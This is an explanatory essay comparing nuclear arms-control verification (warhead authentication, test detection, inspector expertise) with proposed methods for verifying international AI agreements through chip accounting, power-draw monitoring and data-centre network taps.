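UNSCOM let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices in Iraq that had nothing to do with their mandate. Kelley says this ruined UNSCOM's reputation, and in 1999 the UN replaced it with a new commission. He clearly distinguishes these inspectors from the nuclear team, but he had been one of that team's leaders, and a government under inspection might not have seen the difference.

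The best evidence that borrowed experts can be independent comes from 2003, when the agency's Iraq office contradicted the US government's claims about Iraq even though it still had American staff, including Kelley. The result might have been different if the borrowed experts had been the only people able to check the evidence, as they were with the Libyan drawings.

Borrowed staff could also pose a simpler security risk. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapon programme, defected to Jordan and met UN inspectors there. He told them to send out the interpreter they had hired for the meeting, saying the man worked for him.

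An inspectorate also can't count on governments to keep helping. By 2002 the United States was giving the Action Team little information, and only one other government provided significant intelligence. For future cases, Kelley suggests keeping a standby group of inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states who are cleared for weapon secrets. This would save time and let the agency choose its own people instead of taking whomever a government offers. But the inspected state would still face experts from countries that have nuclear weapons and may want to prevent it from having them.

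## How can a warhead or a test be checked when its design is secret?

Nuclear powers that inspect each other have their own bomb designers, so they don't have to borrow experts as the IAEA did in Libya. But each side wants proof about the other's warheads without showing its own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from states without nuclear weapons may not see a warhead's design. For decades, governments avoided the problem by checking things that were not secret.

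### Counting missiles and launchers

From 1972, the first limits on long-range American and Soviet weapons depended on what each side could see from a distance, mostly with satellites, which arms controllers call "national technical means". The agreements limited launchers, which are large and hard to hide. Mayhew and colleagues write that the negotiators were also mainly worried about a surprise attack, and a warhead in storage cannot take part in one. The treaties therefore covered warheads only indirectly, through agreed rules about how many to count for each missile.

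Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), inspectors kept a permanent watch at Votkinsk and its American counterpart. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five. Inspectors mostly counted and measured, but they needed another method to tell the banned Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one and travelled in a similar canister. The Americans measured the neutrons that came through the canister wall, because three warheads give a different pattern from one. The Soviet Union let them measure a known missile for comparison, so they did not need a drawing of either warhead.

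START I, which the two countries signed in 1991 to cut long-range weapons, allowed 28 inspections a year. Fifteen were to check declared numbers, ten to count the warheads on individual missiles, and three to visit sites that a side said it no longer used. Its successor New START, in force from 2011, allowed 18, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Ten of these were for bases with weapons ready for use. The inspectors picked a missile, and the host's crew removed its nose and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

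Inspectors can't open many missiles this way. Suppose one side secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten. If inspectors open ten missiles at random in a year, they have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one with extra warheads. If only one missile in a hundred has them, the chance falls below 10%. The inspections could deter large-scale cheating, but inspectors would probably miss a small excess, however much they knew about warheads.

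New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers each, including launchers not in use. It had also required inspections and regular exchanges of data, set up a commission to settle disputes, and banned each country from interfering with the other's satellites. Much of this had already stopped. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, both sides halted inspections during the pandemic, Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023. Russia promised to keep to the limits after the suspension.

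The last years of the treaty show how much the United States could find out without inspections. It saw no large Russian build-up. But in three successive annual reports, the State Department said it could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, and it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement came from national technical means. The federation suggests that future agreements might rely on satellites, with governments cooperating to make their launchers and bombers easier to monitor. It also estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading more warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers, though it thinks a full increase very unlikely. Satellites would have trouble detecting this, because a missile with three warheads looks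 much like a missile with one.

### Real bombs and fakes: the test of 1967

If governments want to limit warheads themselves, or watch each other destroy them, inspectors need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead. The United States studied this problem in the 1960s. It had proposed that the two superpowers dismantle weapons under observation and give up the uranium-235 in them for peaceful use, with the United States giving up 60,000 kg and the Soviet Union 40,000 kg. Before letting Soviet observers in, American officials wanted to know whether the observers would be convinced and what they would learn.

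Field Test FT-34 ran from June to October 1967 at four plants that normally made or took apart American weapons. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a secret report at the time, describes the test. The organisers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes. The inspectors were 26 American military men who had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training. In teams of two or four, they examined each object and had to call it real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

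The fakes contained real fissile material, so a detector that only detected radioactivity would not expose them. One was a practice bomb with half a kilogram of plutonium in its nose, and the organisers expected inspectors with a Geiger counter to notice that the radioactivity was in the wrong place. Another was an artillery shell that should have failed a more precise radiation measurement, and a third should have failed only an X-ray. The organisers expected the best fake, a mock warhead in the training version of an anti-aircraft missile, to fool everybody.

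The organisers tested four levels of access, and teams worked at lower levels before moving to higher ones. For each level, the table gives the average results and the number of secret facts that inspectors could have learned during the whole process. A fact that came up at more than one stage is counted each time.

| What inspectors could do | Correct calls, all objects | Fakes identified | Secret items exposed |
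|---|---|---|---|
| Look at, measure and weigh the outside | 48% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and analyse neutrons and gamma rays | 75% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray pictures | 80% | 62% | 112 |

Since 56% of the objects were real, a team could have been right that often by calling everything real. When inspectors saw only the outside, they did worse. They missed nearly all the fakes and rejected 15% of the real weapons, sometimes for reasons the report calls questionable.

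Afterwards the organisers gave the same data on paper to five teams from the nuclear weapon laboratories. These specialists did about as well as the officers with the X-ray information (79% correct) and somewhat worse with only the radiation measurements (66% correct, against the officers' 75%). The comparison is imperfect because the specialists never handled the objects, but they should have done much better if the officers had mainly lacked knowledge of weapons. The specialists identified everything correctly only when the organisers described what an inspector with full access to the parts would see. Even then some were only 99% sure, because a tiny change in a component could spoil a bomb without being visible.

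Full access would have revealed many secrets. The organisers asked experts to rate how valuable the information exposed at each level of access would be to a foreign country. On average they gave 9 points to what the outside of the weapons revealed, 97 to what inspectors could learn with X-rays, and 445 to full access. These were personal judgements, and a few very high scores raised the last average. Still, the ratings suggest that the host would have to reveal most of its secrets to raise the inspectors' accuracy from 80% to 100%.

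Some secrets got out in ways nobody had planned. Inspectors worked out the size of a weapon's core from an empty shipping container that was not itself secret. They could learn the frequency of one weapon's radar from the length of its antenna. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a room that workers had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed something secret. A staff paper of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapon plants, raised a similar problem with tools and containers, and suggested a separate building for any demonstration to foreigners. The test's organisers thought a specially designed building and masked weapons could cut the number of secret items from 34 to one at the lowest level of access, but inspectors at that level could hardly tell a bomb from a fake.

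### Who controls the laboratory

The inspectors also had to check the uranium and plutonium that came out of the weapons. In 187 of 504 laboratory operations, the plant's staff secretly tampered with the result. For example, they switched a chemical during the analysis or remotely adjusted the instrument that measures isotopes. The inspectors detected seven of these deceptions.

Most of the seven deceptions came to light by accident. Three were discovered because a rigged instrument failed and gave a reading with too little iron to explain what the inspectors could see in the flask. Another came out when a technician who didn't know about the plan remarked in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed a part the night before. The organisers then tried the same tricks on three professional scientists from the Oak Ridge plant, each a specialist in one of the methods. The scientists worked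 more slowly and listed ways someone might be cheating them, but they caught none of the twelve deceptions they faced.

So the inspectors' skill made little difference when someone else controlled the instruments. This result is less surprising because the organisers had designed the deceptions to be undetectable. Specialists also thought that skilled analysts would probably notice if the host overstated the uranium-235 by more than 5%. The report recommended that inspectors either run their own laboratory in the host country or take the samples home, as the IAEA does with its cloth wipes.

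Weighing gave no better protection. At worst, the inspectors' records of the weight entering and leaving the plants differed by 800 pounds (about 360 kg). That was about 3% of the weight of a batch of weapons but 93% of the weight of the batch's fissile material. The plants' scales were unreliable, and some inspectors made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds. The organisers recommended weighing the fissile material separately on accurate scales.

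Despite these results, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that future teams include people who had designed nuclear components, as well as specialists in X-rays, aerodynamics, chemistry and secrecy rules. It had some reason to, since the inspectors had recorded only 56% of the secret items in front of them and some could not interpret unusual radiation readings. More expert inspectors would collect more, but much of it would be what the host wanted to hide, so less expert inspectors are in some ways more acceptable to the host.

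### Putting a machine in between

An information barrier lets a machine measure a secret object but shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such machines in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The initiative was meant to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, so that neither country could put it back into bombs, even though the shape and composition of the pieces were still secret.

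The machine would measure the neutrons and gamma rays from a sealed container and compare them with limits the parties had agreed in advance. It would check whether there was plutonium inside, whether the mixture of isotopes was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than a certain amount. If the container passed all three checks, a green light would come on. The inspector would never see the measurements, because an expert might work out the design from them.

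Both sides still have to trust the machine. If the host builds it, the inspector will worry about a hidden switch that turns on the green light, and FT-34 had already shown how easily a host can rig an instrument. If the inspector builds it, the host will worry that it secretly stores the measurements. A partial solution is to make many copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But any copy that has measured a real weapon has to stay with the host, so the inspector can never take it apart.

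Mayhew and colleagues write that the parties had not solved this problem when the initiative ended. The parties had covered only plutonium and had not settled what would make the removal of material from weapons irreversible. Mayhew and colleagues also mention a loss of political momentum. The IAEA never put any weapon plutonium under the system the three parties had designed. The parties' work did show that a fairly simple set of questions could take the place of seeing the object, and later projects built on it.

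The United Kingdom and Norway tried out the idea with an inspector from a state that has no nuclear weapons. Chalmers points out that if two friendly nuclear powers check each other, other countries have few opportunities to gain confidence in the result. From 2007 to 2015, British and Norwegian specialists worked out how inspectors could follow a warhead through dismantlement without learning its design. In their first big exercise, in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear power taking apart a mock bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and the British played the inspectors. This way nobody could give away a real secret by mistake. The following year Norwegians inspected a British site.

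Most of the work was tracking the object. The inspectors had to check that a container held what the host said it did, seal it, watch the doors, and confirm that the same container arrived in the next room. The host could cover equipment or keep visitors to a marked path, an arrangement called managed access. The inspectors needed to be good at noticing gaps in the record, which they could practise on cobalt. But they were working with a friendly government on an object that both sides had designed for the exercise, so they learned little about how they would do against a host that wanted to cheat.

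Sweden and the United States joined the British and Norwegians for further exercises from 2015 to 2019, and a wider partnership of countries with and without nuclear weapons has studied the subject since 2014. The UN General Assembly has begun setting up a group of technical experts, which Mayhew and colleagues expect to begin work in 2027.

### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

A machine that checks for only a few properties will pass any object that has them. A host could put enough weapon-grade plutonium into a box and get a green light, even though the box held no bomb. To rule this out, an inspector could compare the object with a real warhead. The host would then have to show that the two match without revealing anything else about either.

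Cryptographers call a proof of this kind a zero-knowledge proof. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a design in *Nature* that applied the idea to warheads. The host shines a beam of neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors. More neutrons get through where there is less material, so the raw counts would form a kind of X-ray picture. The host prevents this by preloading each detector with the count that will bring it up to a fixed total if the warhead is genuine.

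Here is an example with three detectors and a total of 100.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that get through the reference warhead | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Counts the host loads beforehand | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total with a matching warhead** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutrons that get through a fake | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| **Total with the fake** | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the totals. With a genuine warhead, every total is 100, as the inspector knew it would be, so the inspector learns nothing about the 30, 70 and 50. With the fake, the middle total is 120. The host's secret is safe unless it presents a fake, in which case the totals also reveal something about how the fake differs from a genuine warhead.

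Neutrons arrive at random, which causes a subtler leak. A count that averages 30 typically varies by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), and one that averages 70 by about 8.4. If the host always loaded exactly 70 counts into the first detector and 30 into the second, both totals would average 100, but the second would vary more. An inspector who repeated the measurement many times could work out the secret numbers from the variation. The loaded counts therefore have to vary in the same random way, so that every total varies by about 10. With totals of 10,000, the variation is about 100, or 1%, so the inspector can notice much smaller differences between the objects.

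A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to suit the reference warhead and another to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector, who needs only to understand the rules, tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind which object. If the host has loaded the sets differently, half the time they end up behind the wrong objects and the totals are uneven. The chance of getting away with it is 1 in 2 for one round and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

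The inspectors also don't need complicated electronics. The proposed detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The inspector counts the bubbles, so there is no computer for the host to rig or for the inspector to bug. This removes much of the problem that the Trilateral Initiative left unsolved.

Somebody still has to make sure that the reference warhead is real, since a fake will match an identical fake. Inspectors could pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, and then keep it under seal. Two genuine warheads might also differ a little because of their age or how they were made. The test would then reveal the difference, and the inspector might accuse an honest host. Weapon specialists would have to decide how large a difference to allow and whether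 neutrons of a given energy would expose every kind of fake, such as one with the right shape but the wrong isotopes.

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tried the method on real objects, small sets of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell whether two sets matched without learning how the cubes were arranged. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method, which responds to particular isotopes. They passed a beam of high-energy X-rays through an object and then through a foil that scrambled the signal and whose composition the inspector didn't know. The team could distinguish warhead stand-ins made of uranium and plastic from hoaxes. Neither group used a real warhead, which would be thicker, more complicated and more radioactive than these objects. Some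 researchers hope to use similar proofs to check what an AI developer is computing without seeing its trade secrets.

### Hearing an explosion

Nuclear tests are easier to check than warheads in one respect, because the explosion can be detected thousands of kilometres away. Satellites and radioactive dust collectors are usually enough to detect tests in the air. Detecting underground tests requires seismic stations, which also record many earthquakes.

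An earthquake sends out waves that compress the ground and slower waves that shake it from side to side. At a distance of 1,000 km, the slower waves arrive about a minute and a half after the faster ones. A station uses this gap to work out how far away the event was, and several stations together can locate it. They can rule out many events as nuclear tests by depth alone, since nobody has drilled much deeper than 12 km.

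Explosions also move the ground differently from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the rock outward on all sides, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. An earthquake also usually makes stronger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong compression waves. A seismologist can use these differences without knowing anything about bombs, but needs records of known explosions to learn what they look like. Seismology advanced quickly after 1959, largely because the American government paid for research and a worldwide network of stations to detect Soviet tests.

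In the early 1960s, seismologists could not confidently identify many small events, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. American negotiators first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then reduced the number as detection improved, reaching seven by early 1963. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three and would not go higher.

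The gap between three and seven inspections a year mattered for detection. Suppose 30 doubtful events occur in a year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose three events at random, they have a 43% chance of visiting at least one test site, and if they choose seven, a 76% chance. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, which would raise both chances. However, Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying, and Kennedy needed a treaty that the US Senate would approve. More seismology could reduce the number of doubtful events, but it couldn't settle how much spying or cheating each government would risk.

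The two governments gave up on a complete ban and let underground testing continue. In August 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor without entering the other's territory.

A state may also try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which lets the gas expand before it pushes hard on the rock. In 1966, the United States tried this in Mississippi, in a cavity that an earlier, larger nuclear test had left in a salt formation. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. A government would have to dig a large cavity in secret and prevent radioactive gas from leaking out, so the method suits small tests better than large ones.

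### How big was it?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of the explosive TNT. To check this, each side had to convert the size of a seismic signal into the size of a bomb. Seismologists use a formula of the form

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

where the constant *a* depends on the rock at the test site and beneath it. The Americans knew the right value for their own site in Nevada, since they knew how large their bombs were. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and weakens the waves, while the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that carries them well. The same bomb produced a stronger signal there.

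The error could be large. If *a* is 4.45 at Semipalatinsk, a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 6.1. If *a* is 0.35 lower in Nevada, using the Nevada value for the Soviet test gives a yield of about 440 kilotons, nearly three times the limit. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union was probably breaking the treaty, while many seismologists argued that the official method overestimated Soviet yields for reasons like this.

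The Americans had more experience of nuclear testing than anyone, but they needed the yields of some Soviet tests to set the constant used to estimate yield from seismic signals. The 1974 treaty provided for each side to hand over yield data, but it did not come into force until 1990. In 1988 the two countries let each other's scientists measure one explosion at each test site. An inspector in this position needs some honest data from the inspected party, or at least data that it can verify on the spot.

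### The network and North Korea

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, governments agreed to build a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories. The network includes seismic stations, instruments that detect sound waves in the oceans and the air, and filters that collect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, and all the governments that have signed the treaty can use it, so a small country can examine evidence that once only a superpower could collect.

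North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first explosion was tiny for a nuclear weapon, less than a kiloton by most estimates, and the monitoring network was far from complete, but its stations still detected it. Seismic waves can show that something exploded but not that the explosion was nuclear, so stations also look for radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. About two weeks after the first test, a station in northern Canada detected traces of it. After the second test, in 2009, the stations recorded a clear seismic signal but found no xenon. After the third, in 2013, more than seven weeks passed before a station in Japan detected xenon. Detecting the gas depends largely on whether the tunnel leaks and which way the wind blows.

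North Korea's sixth test, in September 2017, was by far its largest, with a magnitude of about 6. Estimates of its yield ranged from about 100 kilotons to more than 250, partly because North Korea had never shared the data needed to convert magnitude to yield at its test site. North Korea said the device was a hydrogen bomb. The size of the explosion made this plausible, but the seismic signal could not show how the bomb worked or whether it would fit on a missile.

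The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion and look for leaking gas and signs of drilling. No such inspection has been possible, because the treaty has not come into force and North Korea has not signed it.

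## Can AI development be counted the way uranium is?

People who want to verify AI agreements have looked for an equivalent of fissile material, and most have settled on the specialised chips that train and run large models. If making a dangerous model always takes thousands of these chips for months, an inspector who knows where the chips are and how they are being used may not need to understand the model.

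The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, gives the usual case for counting compute. Developers of the most capable systems need it, and the amount they use in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large-scale development also fills data centres with hardware, which is easier to detect than data or algorithms. Governments can also withhold chips, which they can't do with a method that is already known.

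Baker's comparison found that companies and governments both use uranium and chips, mostly for peaceful purposes, at sites that hold secrets worth protecting. An inspectorate could keep accounts of either. The chip trade should be easier to watch, since only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. But Baker found no obvious AI equivalent of wiping a surface to find particles of nuclear material. A data centre looks the same whether or not it has trained a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish what a piece of software did.

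Baker still concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would also need to set up an inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could strengthen quickly in a crisis, as they strengthened the IAEA's after Iraq.

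### Keeping accounts of chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track AI chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. They point out that a hidden data centre may be hard to detect and that several small ones may be able to work together, but the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival.

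In the system Baker sketches, instruments on the machines in chip factories would record output, and monitors would be stationed at the gates, as Americans were at Votkinsk. Inspectors would also watch the factories' purchases of materials for signs of unreported production. At a data centre, they would pick serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips. Cameras would cover storage and transport, and owners would scrap old chips only at declared sites.

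Scher and Thiergart think governments could start counting chips immediately if they let inspectors in. An inspector would need to tell one type of chip from another and spot counterfeits, perhaps with a laboratory's help, but would not need to know how to train a model.

The nuclear record for this kind of work is good. Baker found no case, in about 50 years of full treaty safeguards, of a state trying to take a significant quantity of material from a plant under inspection, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. States that cheated on a large scale built secret plants. The AI equivalent would be a stock of unrecorded chips, and those sold before the counting began would be the hardest to find. Laboratories could date North Korea's old plutonium, but they cannot tell from an old chip what it has computed.

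Chips might also report their location by replying to signals from servers in known places, since the delay would limit how far away a chip could be. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches the server within one millisecond of its signal is at most 150 km away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against this.

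### How many chips matter?

The usual AI equivalent of the significant quantity is a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP). A US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 40% of its peak speed. Each chip would do about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the run would need about 32,000 of them. The older A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at the same 40% the run would need about 103,000.

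An inspectorate could reasonably hope to notice either number, but developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. The table shows how the number of chips needed would fall over three years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold or sixfold a year. The last column assumes that the operator of a million declared chips has secretly removed enough for the run. It gives the number of chips that inspectors must ask to see for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

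| | Compute for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days | Random checks among a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 94 |
| After three years, falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| After three years, falling sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 150 | 20,000 |

Inspectors could check 20,000 serial numbers if they had to. But someone who needs only 150 chips may not have to take them from a declared data centre, since they could buy that many gradually and fit them in one room.

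Inspectors would also have less time to detect a run. If the owner of 32,000 lawful chips used all of them for the same task after three years, the run would take just over three days at the threefold rate, or ten hours at the sixfold rate. Inspectors who visited monthly could stop a 90-day run partway through but would probably miss a ten-hour one.

The best-known estimate of this progress supports a figure close to threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given score on text-prediction tests had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is slightly beyond the fast end. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that progress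 had reached about fourfold a year.

Later work gives some reason to think that small secret runs would benefit less. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to trace the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for the whole period. They attributed most of what they could explain to one change, the switch to the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the size of the run. If other improvements behave the same way, a run of 150 chips would gain less than the average suggests, and the last row of the table is too pessimistic. On the other hand, Ho's estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

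The significant quantity does not shrink like this. If it did, the 8 kg set for plutonium would have fallen to 300 g after three years, or 37 g at the faster rate. Critics want the figure cut to about 1 kg because they dispute the physics of small bombs, and they do not expect to ask for another cut next year. No design will explode below a certain amount of plutonium, but nobody knows where the corresponding limit is for AI.

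How much the shrinking matters depends on what the inspectorate is trying to prevent. If training compute at the frontier keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold in three years, and the largest run will need about 2 million of the same chips. An attempt to overtake everyone else would still be conspicuous, but a repeat of what the leaders did three years earlier would be much harder to find. Missing such a run may be tolerable if the danger comes from being ahead, as it might with a military advantage, but it is less tolerable if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because it can still do so after better models appear.

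One answer is to keep lowering the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The paper cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament. The panel would set the new figure by looking for models that match an earlier model's scores on broad tests with less compute. The paper recommends a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

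Lowering the threshold keeps the rule accurate but extends it to more people. A limit that once affected a few companies would, after three years, apply to anyone with 1,200 chips, and later to many universities and ordinary businesses, adding to the inspectorate's work.

Another answer is to slow the progress itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine FLOP limits and chip tracking with a ban on research that makes the agreement harder to verify. This might keep the threshold useful for much longer. But inspectors enforcing the ban would have to recognise which research projects could reduce the compute needed for training, which takes far more expertise than counting chips. The consultants of 1946 had the same difficulty with new ways of separating uranium.

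### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspectorate that has found the chips still has to check how their owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of such checks. This working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, draws partly on 18 interviews with experts and covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

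The authors divide verification into three checks: that declared work is what the developer says it is and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. They propose six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be enough by itself if governments fully built it. The table covers these six and two supporting methods, chip inventories and satellite pictures.

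| Method | What inspectors observe | What it can show | How far along it is | What an inspector with no frontier skill could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Serial numbers, sales records, camera footage | Declared chips are where they should be | Could start now, given access | Nearly all of it |
| Satellite pictures and electricity records | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply | A large data centre probably exists | Governments already have the means | Most of it, after training in reading images |
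| Security features in chips | Records that the chip makes and signs | Which program ran | Basic versions are on sale, but a determined state could probably defeat them | Read the result, but not judge whether the chip is sound |
| Power sensors | Changes in the electricity that chips draw | Whether chips are probably training a model, and a rough limit on hidden work | Tests on single chips and simulated data centres | Install and guard the sensors, and run software that specialists wrote |
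| Network taps | Fingerprints of the data moving between chips or leaving the site | Records shown later match the data that passed | Designs and some suitable components | Install the taps and choose records at random |
| Re-running samples of work | The declared program, its data and its results | The declared work really took place | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust | Choose the samples and compare the results |
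| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | What people inside know | Any violation that a source knows about | Governments have long experience of all three | Most of it, with an adviser to assess technical claims |

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, reaches the somewhat more hopeful conclusion that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include installing special-purpose checking equipment and building a data centre that both sides had verified.

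### Power

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The power they draw rises and falls with the same rhythm. Chips that answer users' questions draw power much less regularly, because the questions arrive at different times and vary in length.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 other tasks. Their software used these recordings to distinguish between training a model, running one, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it.

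They also disguised training in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after showing it examples of the others. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule for it. This looks like an arms race, with each side adapting to the other. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would train more slowly even if undetected.

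A probe on every chip would be expensive, and operators would object to it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a single meter on the power supply to a whole data centre. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Only one of eight ways to hide a run defeated the meter, and only for part of the time. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, hiding this way took roughly two to nearly four times as much compute to train an equally good model. However, the power data came from a mathematical model, because the team had no measurements from a real data centre. The meter also detects training only by its rhythm of power use, so any other work with the same rhythm would set it off.

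An inspector could install such a meter and read its alarm without knowing why the power rises and falls. The people who write the detection software need to understand training well, and would have to revise the software as developers changed their methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) goes further and tries to check whether a chip is doing the particular work its operator declared, which is closer to comparing a warhead with a reference. That study also used a single H200.

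Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on hidden computing. Even under the most favourable conditions, with inspectors able to re-run the declared work, an operator could still hide computing equal to about 6% of the machines' capacity. For a data centre with 32,000 chips, 6% of what the chips deliver in 90 days is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a small part of a 10²⁶ FLOP run but more than the whole run in the second row of the earlier table. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem, because a small percentage of the material they handle can still be a significant amount.

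### Taps and repeated work

Inspectors could also check the data that goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device calculates hashes of everything that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if someone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspectors receive the hashes while the operator keeps the data.

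Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers can check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared work to see if it gives the same results. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. That chance does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

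Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device, as in the Trilateral Initiative. The designers address this by splitting the light in the cable with passive glass parts, which let the operator see that the inspectors receive only hashes. The two sides jointly produce any random numbers the device needs, using a kind of electronic coin toss. The system doesn't need any chip that both sides trust. The designers expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration model in a few months.

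The device is meant to stop anyone from sending the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables. It cannot prevent the work itself, and it is effective only if guards and cameras stop people from carrying the results out of the building. It also does nothing about data centres unknown to inspectors.

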